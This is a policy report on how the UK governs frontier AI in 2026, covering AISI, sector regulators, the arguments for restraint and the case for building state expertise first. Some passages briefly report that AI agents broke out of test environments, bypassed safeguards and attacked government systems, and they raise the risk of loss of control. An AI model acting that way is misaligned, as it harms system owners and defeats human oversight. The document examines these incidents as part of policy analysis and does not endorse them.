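# How the UK should govern advanced AI and other frontier technologies: the cases for active oversight, state expertise and restraint

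## What the dispute is about and how British policy reached this point

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and the United Kingdom has no law specific to them. Since 2023 British governments have relied on an expert public body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and researches their risks. Companies give it access voluntarily. AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to hand over a model, report an accident or delay a release.

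In late 2026 politicians disagreed about whether this arrangement was adequate. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, called for legislation that would include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July, told a committee of senior MPs that "we're at the tipping point" beyond which AI could do significant harm (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also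 told the BBC that a national law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

The prime minister and the business secretary differ more in how alarmed they are prepared to sound than in policy. On the day of the warning, the Prime Minister's Office called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain hopes to conclude it while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The only legislation the office promised was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about essential services and their IT suppliers. Two days later, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that ministers would seek agreement abroad before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. So the quarrel over a bill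 is mostly between the government and MPs outside it, rather than between Burnham and Reynolds.

### Knowing, setting standards and compelling

People use "governing AI" to mean three different activities. A state can *know* what AI models do by employing people to test and study them. It can *set standards*, which are agreed written specifications for building, testing or managing something, and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. It can also *compel* companies to act if it has statutory power, which comes from an Act of Parliament. Without that power, officials who want to see a model need the company's agreement.

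Britain has put most of its effort into understanding advanced AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government so that AISI would retain access to the most powerful models before their release. This work ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. It succeeded, and AISI was by then evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with statutory power would have sent the companies a notice requiring access. Reynolds's objection depends on whether a foreign company would then have complied or kept its product out of Britain.

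Work on standards has barely begun. Burnham has asked AISI to publish details of new international standards in time for the G20 meeting in Miami.

People take three positions, depending on how much weight they give each activity. Supporters of laissez-faire want government to add no AI-specific rules and to act only on demonstrated harm, through general law. A larger group in and around government would build state expertise and standards now and legislate once officials know enough to write a good law. Others want Parliament to pass a frontier AI law soon and set up a regulator with the power to enforce it. As of December 2026, government policy is closest to the second position.

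### How Britain regulates AI today

Britain uses sector-based regulation for AI, leaving it to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, each within its own field. These regulators have statutory powers. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan answers to the financial regulator for the result, much as it would if a clerk had decided.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, provided an early example. In 2023 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave its users a chatbot called My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology. That October the regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice because Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, particularly children's. Snap redid its assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case, satisfied that the company now complied. The case required no new law,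 but it dealt only with Snap, which had offered the chatbot to British teenagers, and with one kind of risk. It did not examine whether OpenAI's underlying model was safe in other respects.

Courts also apply general law to AI, especially copyright. At Labour's 2026 conference, Narayan argued that copyright already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so there was no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to lawyers. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the position, because training a model on unlicensed material exposes a developer to a civil suit from the owners but is not banned. The nearest test so far is the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about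 training because it accepted there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. Since the frontier companies are mostly foreign, copyright is a poor substitute for a safety law. It may discourage companies from training models in Britain, but it has little bearing on the danger of a model trained in California and used in British hospitals.

Some technologies are not fully covered by any regulator, and the government acknowledges that chatbots are an example. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services on which people share content with one another, so a chatbot that is neither can fall outside it. On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the duty to protect users from illegal content (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

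Enforcement is a further difficulty. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, said in a Commons debate that inspectors can audit a service provided by people but have "no mechanism" for auditing one provided by an AI tool (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025). Some regulators have got much further with this than others, and Mohamed's claim is too strong for data protection, as the Snap case suggests.

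The largest gap is in the oversight of models themselves. Sector regulators act when somebody uses AI in their sector, so they do not cover a developer that trains a model, runs it internally for months and then releases it. Some of the worst risks arise at that stage, including loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. No British regulator is responsible for looking for this risk. The MPs' committee counted ten gaps of this kind, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model and to halt one.

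### From the 2023 white paper to the end of the Starmer government

The present approach dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers asked the existing regulators to apply five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
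- contestability and redress

The principles were non-statutory, so neither a company nor a regulator broke the law by disregarding them. Ministers expected to place a duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but left office without doing so.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was first called, to do Britain's share of that testing.

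The developers' promise was voluntary, and some of them did not keep it. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the new institute had been unable to access some companies' models, and called on the next government to identify any developer that had refused, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The committee still supported the sector-based approach in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2026 a different committee, which scrutinises the business department, asked for a statutory duty on developers.

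Before the general election of July 2024, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim in less specific terms, but no bill followed. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards national security and crime, and away from subjects such as bias.

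Ministers under Keir Starmer explored a law on the testing of AI models, which was narrower than the manifesto promise. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that the effort had lapsed. EconoTimes, in *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), reported that in December the business secretary, Reynolds, rejected mandatory outside testing of models before their public release, a kind of measure that ministers of the same party had recently been looking into.

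### Burnham's government and who holds the AI brief

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023 and which had run AI policy since. Koopman (2026), in *'Phenomenal waste of time'*, reported the first complaints on 21 July. The government argued that technology is part of every industry and public service, so a separate department would cut it off from them. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quoted Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, criticising the old department for low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress.

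Responsibility for AI policy is now spread across several parts of government. The Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would take over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI. Narayan is a minister there who attends Cabinet but is not a full member. Narayan also leads a new AI Taskforce, a unit that carries out the prime minister's AI agenda. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. The unit reports to Narayan and the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and is based with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

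Jones (2026) noted in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* that Reynolds came back as business secretary with science added to the job. Ball reported, citing the digital government specialist Tom Loosemore, that the business department would be responsible for both firms' adoption of AI and "frontier and emerging technologies". Online safety, along with oversight of the communications regulator Ofcom, went to the culture department under Lisa Nandy. Ball worried that responsibility had been spread so thinly that nobody might be in control, and that it was unclear how much the AI minister would oversee from day to day.

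There is some truth in that. The minister who rejected a frontier AI law in December runs neither AI strategy nor AISI. The Commons committee that has pressed hardest for a law scrutinises the business department, but the minister who answers its letters on AI regulation works in the Cabinet Office.

Pressure for a law grew in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI companies were failing to act responsibly. There were also reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, wrote to ask where the government stood. In a reply dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which committed ministers to very little.

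The October statement was more definite. Narayan announced plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and said ministers were considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance on reporting near misses. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Accounts differ on how far it goes. Telecompaper, in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, described a measure to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as granting very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Much will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make later under an Act. If Smith is right, the government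 has already asked Parliament for some of the compulsory powers that Reynolds argued against in December.

On 30 November Burnham announced more money and a new AI Cabinet Committee. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The committee, which Burnham chairs, is meant to make the most of AI and keep it safe. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who settle policy across departments. Its decisions bind the whole government as those of the full Cabinet do, an authority the Taskforce lacks. Because responsibility for AI is divided among the Cabinet Office, the business department and the culture department, the committee is the obvious place for ministers to argue over legislation, and Burnham, as prime minister and chair, can settle the disagreement.

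### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The laws that set up devolution do not mention AI, so whether Westminster or a devolved government decides depends on what the AI is used for. Westminster reserves data protection, telecommunications and internet services, intellectual property, product safety and national security, which cover most of what a frontier AI law would regulate. The devolved governments run health, education and economic development, and in Scotland and Northern Ireland policing and justice too, so they decide how hospitals, schools and (outside Wales) police forces use AI. The Scottish Government published an AI strategy in 2021 and has a public register of the AI that public bodies use. The Welsh Government has worked with trade unions and public employers on guidance about software that manages staff. Northern Ireland has a publicly funded centre at its two main universities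 that helps local firms adopt AI. The UK government has also set up AI growth zones, where it speeds up planning and permits for data centres. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that the bids for these zones had come from local authorities, universities and companies, and that the attraction was semiconductors in Scotland and south Wales and planned small nuclear reactors in north Wales (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). None of the three devolved governments has tried to regulate frontier developers, and Westminster's reserved powers leave them little room to do so.

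### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the British argument is about when government should act. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can steer it cheaply but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

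British politicians often cite the internet as an example of regulating too late. In a Commons debate in December 2025, according to Westminster Brief's transcript, an MP who had once worked for Ofcom recalled that "we refrained from regulating the internet" in order to support innovation. The MP thought that large companies had taken over most of it as a result, leaving it less diverse and less safe than people might have wanted. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, when the companies it applied to already had billions of users. The example is limited evidence for regulating early, because nobody knows what rules Parliament would have written in 2000, or whether they would have fitted the services that people went on to use.

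Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. This advice is hard to follow for frontier AI, because some of the decisions are made by companies and cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone can copy and run it, and no one can recall it.

Both halves of the dilemma appear in the letter from AISI that Burnham read out on 30 November, which is transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI's staff told the prime minister that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, but that how far it will go is highly uncertain. MPs who want a law base their case on the speed. They argue that Parliament may have only a short time in which it can still act easily, so it should take powers now and fill in the detail as it learns. Those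 who would build expertise first want to pay for people who can find out sooner what the models do, before the country commits itself to rules. Supporters of laissez-faire accept that the state will often act late, but they think this is a smaller error than passing a bad law early, because some people will gain an interest in keeping that law and it will become hard to repeal.

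## The case for leaving advanced AI to existing law and the market

People who favour restraint want the state to use existing laws and regulators before it writes rules specific to AI. They point out that Britain already has criminal law, negligence, consumer law, equality law, data protection law and sector regulators. Hardly anybody in British politics wants AI to be free of law. Supporters of restraint disagree about what to do when existing laws fall short. A few would add nothing and repeal some existing law. Most object to rules that come early or cover every use of AI, but would accept a narrow rule once somebody has shown a harm.

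### British advocates of restraint

In the 2023 white paper, ministers argued that the danger of AI depends on what people use it for, so a chatbot that answers queries for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as similar software that helps doctors with a diagnosis. A regulator that knows the field can judge the difference. Ministers also thought that "rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation and make government slower to react when the technology changed. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, describes the result as light regulation of how AI is used and no direct regulation of the underlying technology.

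Labour ministers have kept much of this approach. In January 2026, the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. That June, a minister told the House of Lords that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). The word "most" leaves room to treat frontier models separately, as Labour promised in 2024.

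The free-market institutes go further, though not as far as their reputation suggests. In research for the Institute of Economic Affairs, announced in *IEA research urges shake-up of regulatory regime with a British innovation principle* (2021), Victoria Hewson proposed an "innovation principle" to offset the precautionary principle, which lets a state restrict something before anyone has proved it dangerous. Two years later Matthew Lesh, the institute's policy director, responded to a speech by Rishi Sunak on AI safety with *AI overregulation risks human progress*. Lesh objected to the state acting early, warning that precautionary rules could make Britain "an AI backwater", but accepted that safety measures "will be necessary to tackle specific problems as they arise".

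In *The UK risks leading the world in overregulating tech*, Mark Littlewood, then the institute's director general, predicted that Britain would start with "a fairly balanced approach" and then apply a "ratchet effect", growing steadily more risk-averse. Anyone who accepts that prediction has a reason to resist even a modest first law, because a broader one may follow.

Joanna Marchong of the Adam Smith Institute made a general complaint about the King's Speech of May 2026, saying that a government with more than 35 bills plainly thought Britain suffered from too little legislation. The IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted that none of those bills was about AI. The institute's thinking on AI itself has mixed origins. A former communications director of the institute, who had since joined the AI safety company Conjecture, co-wrote its 2023 paper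 on the subject (Axiotes and Bolland, 2023).

Industry bodies mostly ask for law that suits them. The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies, wants ministers to hurry with regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try new products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. It would use them to "identify and dismantle legislation that inhibits growth", as summarised in MLex's *UK should rush out AI sandboxes to allow startups to flourish* (2026). The trade association techUK asks for regulation that is "pragmatic, flexible and pro-innovation", and welcomed the recent Data (Use and Access) Act as an enormous opportunity. On copyright, Ali and Walker, deputy heads of the two bodies, wrote in *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI* that creators should have mechanisms to express their rights.

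Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said in July 2026 that Britain should not "overregulate to the point where the companies don't even come here" (Koopman, 2026). She said of the technology, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." Most of her speech concerned other obstacles, such as industrial electricity at four times the American price. By then, British AI companies had raised a record $12.6 billion of venture capital in six months. That fits the claim that light rules attract investment but doesn't establish it, since AI investment was booming in many places.

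Reform UK has gone furthest towards repeal. Nigel Farage and Robert Jenrick promised to replace the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, with one modelled on New Zealand's, where the largest fine is NZ$50,000 (The Next Web's *Reform UK wants to scrap the UK GDPR*). The British maximum is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The pledge isn't about frontier AI, but it would weaken one of the laws that the case for leaving AI to existing law depends on. The Information Commissioner, for example, used the UK GDPR against Snap's chatbot.

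### The knowledge problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. The facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people, and many of these facts are local, short-lived or hard to put into words. Prices let people act on them without anyone having to collect them. If a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

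Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs:

1. A good rule depends on knowing what a technology does, what it will soon do, and what people would use it for if left alone.
2. Developers and users hold this knowledge in pieces, and nobody yet holds the part that people will discover only by trying things.
3. Developers release new models every few months, and a major bill can take Parliament a year.
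4. So a rule will probably fit the technology badly by the time it takes effect. Officials will struggle to notice, because nobody can count the products that the rule prevented.

Sunak made a version of this argument in the speech that Lesh was answering, when he asked how ministers could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the US-based International Center for Law & Economics, goes further and concludes that government cannot regulate AI effectively at all, because no regulator knows enough "to determine what AI should become". The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, for example, sorted systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add some while the bill was going through.

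Hayek accepted more regulation than this use of his argument suggests. He opposed planners deciding what an economy should produce, but in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours as compatible with competition. A duty on AI developers to report serious accidents looks much more like these rules than like a production plan. It requires officials to predict almost nothing and gives them knowledge they lack.

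Contributors to *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, also start from Hayek, but they want regulators to admit that their knowledge is partial and provisional and to let this shape how they design a rule, not whether they make one. For instance, a rule might lapse after three years unless Parliament renewed it. Regulators' ignorance is not always a reason not to regulate, either. *Artificial Regulation* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes both too much and too little regulation to regulators' inability to know whether a rule will work, which leads them to rely on rules of thumb.

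The claim that knowledge about AI is dispersed is also only partly true. Knowledge of how people will use a model is dispersed, but knowledge of what an unreleased model can do belongs mostly to the company that trained it, and no market price passes it on to the public. The economist Acemoglu (2023) argued that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have changed the circumstances.

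Defenders reply that provisional rules rarely stay provisional. Littlewood's ratchet is one version of this, and the International Center for Law & Economics adds that the political process would steadily transform whatever limited oversight legislators began with. The warning is fair, but it is a different argument from Hayek's and needs evidence about whether British technology law has grown in that way. Hayek's knowledge problem counts heavily against a statute that prescribes how developers build or test a model, but much less against one that requires them to disclose what they have found.

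### Permissionless innovation

The next argument takes its name from *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer that contrasts two defaults. Under a precautionary default, an inventor must show that a product is safe before selling it. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the permissionless default as allowing experiments unless the technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and using targeted law to deal with specific abuses.

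The case for the permissionless default is that the state can find and repair its mistakes more easily if it allows products first and corrects problems afterwards. When a bad product is allowed, people see the damage, complain, sue and change the rules, but nobody notices when a good product is blocked, because the people who would have benefited never learn what they missed. Most products do limited harm, and courts can order compensation.

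The Snap case went roughly as Thierer would want, since the company needed no licence to launch its chatbot and the correction came afterwards. But the duty Snap might have breached was precautionary, because the UK GDPR requires companies to assess high risks to privacy before they start processing people's data.

Correcting harm afterwards works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to a cause. The party responsible must be within reach of a court and able to pay, and it must still be possible to correct the harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed these conditions in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that lawsuits after the event work well when, as in Hayek's argument, firms know more about their risks than regulators do, but work badly when a firm could escape being sued or cause more damage than it can pay for.

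Suppose a company with £1 billion of assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected harm is £100 million, so society would gain by spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can lose only its £1 billion, so its own expected loss is £1 million, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that. Frontier AI developers are far richer than this company, but the accidents people fear from frontier AI are also larger.

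Compensation could not remedy some harms. A court cannot compensate people killed by a biological weapon, and if humans lost control of an AI system, nobody would be able to correct the mistake. The release of an open-weight model is a clearer example, because nobody can recall the model and the point does not depend on speculation about future abilities. For this reason, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among its ten gaps.

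Thierer's side answers that the exception for concrete threats already covers such cases, and that delay can also be irreversible, since a patient may die while a regulator considers an AI-designed drug. It adds that if the bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to stop a technology, most technologies would have been stopped. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object that advocates of permissionless innovation avoid the harder argument by treating precaution as a kind of Luddism. Few supporters of a British bill propose to license every chatbot.

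The argument about delay is a good one where a rule would hold up thousands of useful products, but it is weaker against a check on a few frontier releases a year. The exception depends on somebody deciding that a threat has become concrete before the release that makes it irreversible. The MPs' committee noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Nobody died, and companies and governments dealt with these incidents after they happened, which gives Thierer's position some support. But the incidents also make it harder to call the threat hypothetical. A permissionless default therefore needs somebody outside the companies who can examine a model early and judge whether it falls under the exception, and someone with the authority to act on that judgement.

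### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why this is to be expected. A rule that shuts out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each consumer pennies, so the firms lobby, the consumers don't, and politicians respond to those who do. Stigler found that American states in the 1930s allowed heavier lorry loads where farmers had many lorries, and set tighter limits where road haulage most threatened the railways' business.

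Critics of AI regulation argue that leading developers have the money and contacts to shape any law. They add that much of the cost of complying is the same for large and small companies, so a £5 million audit that is trivial for a firm with billions in revenue would ruin one with £10 million. They conclude that a law written with the leaders' help will tend to protect the leaders from challengers, whatever it does for safety. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives this risk of capture as one reason for legal restraint, and concludes that "the law must not chase" technology, however fast it moves.

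In November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's plan for American AI legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had outlined the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next.

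A company's support for a rule is better evidence of the company's interests than of the rule's merits. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic itself, and a waiting period would hold back the leading company most. On the other hand, the leaders would all slow down together, which none of them could risk doing alone, and a power to block training could also stop a newcomer from catching up. Parliament could exempt small firms by applying a law only to the few companies at the frontier, as Labour's manifesto proposed, but critics answer that a later government could lower the threshold. Stigler's theory is a reason to be suspicious of the details, especially any provision that would burden a rival's open-weight model more than the sponsor's closed one, but it does not show that every rule is worse than none. Companies also lobby against rules, and persuading a government not to legislate is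 equally a form of capture.

The same argument applies to voluntary arrangements. AISI needs a company's consent to see its unreleased models, and it will want to see next year's model too, so it has a motive not to embarrass the company. The companies also benefit, because a government body's examination of their product adds to their standing and gives ministers a reason to say that no law is needed. These incentives don't prove that AISI has softened a finding. The voluntary scheme is safer than statutory regulation in that AISI cannot grant licences or keep a competitor out of the market, and so has less to offer a firm that wants protection. But officials with a statutory power to inspect would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

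Bodies that remove rules face the same pressure. Lord Willetts chairs the Regulatory Innovation Office, which the government set up in 2024 to help regulators make way for new technologies. In *Regulation and innovation* (Policy Institute at King's College London, 2026), he describes learning from cases that individual companies brought to the office, and thanks techUK and the Startup Coalition for their help. This is a sensible way to find out which rules get in the way, but the people who benefit from a rule, such as patients or tenants, are likely to be absent from the process. The risk of capture is a good reason for AISI to publish its terms of access and its results, and for the Regulatory Innovation Office to be similarly open.

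### How far existing law reaches

The argument from existing law starts from the idea that a harm is the same whatever tool causes it. Defrauding someone with a cloned voice is still fraud, and an employer who rejects women because software ranked them lower has still discriminated. If courts and regulators can already punish these things, an AI statute would duplicate existing law, and the overlap would lead to more disputes.

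The argument that existing law is enough is convincing for most everyday uses of AI, but less so where the law assumes a human wrongdoer or a physical product. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime if somebody intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. When an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to, there may be no such person. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but lawyers doubt that it covers downloaded software. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done, using evidence held by the defendant.

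This law covers almost no near misses. A civil claim needs a loss, so no one has reason to sue over a dangerous model that hurts nobody. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, rejects "wait and see" partly because existing laws may not cover new, systemic risks. Lord Holmes is a Conservative peer, so the party is not united on this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found gaps in regulators' coverage and funding, as reported in GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*.

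Supporters of restraint can answer that Parliament should fix each gap as it appears. The culture department's consultation on chatbots is an example of this approach. An amendment costs less than a new regime and deals with a problem that someone has found. But the approach still requires spending money. The Tony Blair Institute, which would accept a narrow frontier bill, says in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that existing regulators need much more funding, more AI expertise and more powers. Politicians who want to cut back those regulators undermine their own case for relying on them.

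### National rules and foreign developers

The last argument, and the one ministers use most, is that a British law would burden people in Britain while leaving the danger largely unchanged. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, and a British Act cannot govern what happens in a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Anyone can download an open-weight model, wherever its developer is based. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds based the argument on the concentration of development in two countries. Smith, who accepts that AI risks are real and that government has a role in reducing them, adds that Britain has no general-purpose model of its own to fall back on.

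Badenoch claims that Britain can't control AI and that its rules could frighten AI companies away. Both claims can be true if a British law would be too weak to change how developers build their models but troublesome enough to make them sell elsewhere. Whether companies would do so is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a duty to report accidents and a power to stop a release.

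Supporters of a law accept much of the premise. The MPs' committee itself wrote that most of the advanced developers are "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach" and that open-weight models are hard to control after release. But a state can set conditions on what foreign companies sell within its borders without governing what they do in their own countries. The UK GDPR and the Online Safety Act both apply to foreign firms with British users. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* describes a meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where researchers discussed six ways a domestic law could have international effect, each with its own drawbacks. They also suggested offering free safety evaluations to open-source developers as an inexpensive way to draw them in.

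None of this stops a criminal from running a downloaded model on a private computer, so the futility argument holds in that case. It also holds against international agreements, unless they persuade the developer's own government to act before release. Reynolds and Burnham favour such an agreement, but a treaty changes domestic law in Britain only when Parliament passes an Act to give it effect. If the Manchester Compact puts binding duties on AI companies, ministers will still need legislation to enforce them.

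## The case for state expertise and narrow measures before a general law

Ministers share some of these doubts about a national law, but they want to act before harm occurs rather than leave it to the courts. They prefer to employ people who understand frontier models, use their expertise to strengthen the country's defences, and legislate on particular problems as they find them. A general law might come later.

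The AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave the fullest defence of this position in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, delivered at Imperial College London on 12 October. Narayan began with the children who worked in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but the laws "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". The factory inspectorate followed in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people requires institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws.

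The example only partly supports that conclusion. Parliament created the inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter mills, whereas AISI's staff enter AI companies by invitation. Narayan also did not speak against legislation as such, and took pride in a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and in the announcement of a social media ban for under-16s. Each of these bans addresses one known harm to an identifiable group, but a law on frontier models would have to address harms that have mostly not happened yet.

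### The argument from unequal information

A company that trains a frontier model knows what data it used, how the model did in every internal test, what went wrong and what the next model can already do. Outsiders see only the finished product and whatever the company publishes. Because of this gap, which economists call asymmetric information, officials cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one by reading their safety reports, and once a rule exists they cannot easily tell who is following it. Narayan told Parliament that government "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks.

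Hayek's objection is weaker here because a few companies hold this knowledge. A state that hires good testers and gets them access to those companies can acquire a fair amount of it.

Rules written without this knowledge miss their target. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Legislators chose this measure because they could apply it before anyone knew what a model could do. Developers have since learned to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, and to improve results by letting a model work for longer on each answer. A new model below the threshold can therefore be more dangerous than an old one above it. The Act reduces this problem by letting the European Commission move the threshold, but the Commission needs technical staff to advise it when to do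 so and how far.

Expertise is also useful whatever Parliament later decides. The regulator will need testers if Parliament passes a law, and even if it never does, they can still warn ministers and help defend public services. A statute is riskier, because a badly designed one takes years to repair. Suppose there are two designs for a law, each equally likely to be right. The right law would bring benefits of £100 million a year and the wrong one would do £40 million of damage a year. Legislating at once is then worth £30 million a year on average, or £150 million over five years if Parliament never corrects a mistake. Waiting a year to find out which design is right, and then passing it, is worth £400 million over the same five years.

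That result depends heavily on its assumptions. If Parliament could correct a wrong law after a year, legislating at once would be worth £430 million, slightly more than waiting. One serious accident in the year without a law could also reverse the result. The weakest assumption is that officials learn as much without a law as with one, since they would learn a great deal from a law that made companies hand over their test results.

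Britain has fewer customers than the United States or the European Union, so it is less able to make foreign companies follow its rules by threatening to shut them out of its market. But companies and other governments find its testing team useful, and ministers hope this will give Britain a say in international standards. On the day of Narayan's speech, AISI published a first view of where it wanted to see progress on standards.

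Events in the autumn tested this claim. The minister spoke of "retaining" AISI's access to unreleased models, but Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States and that AISI was resuming its work. The US government's decision to let AISI back in suggests that somebody there valued it, though it is hard to separate the effect of AISI's reputation from that of ordinary diplomacy and a royal invitation. The episode also showed that the US government controlled this access. A statutory power might not have helped the UK much, because an American company would be slow to obey a British notice if its own government had forbidden it to comply.

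### The October 2026 package

In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Narayan set out what the position means in practice. Work on cyber defence was the most advanced. In two pilot programmes, government experts used frontier AI to search the software of 18 departments, and found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 548 code repositories, where programmers store their code. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work, to be led jointly with the security and cyber ministers. Muncaster reports that Narayan also said in the speech that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time taken to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight.

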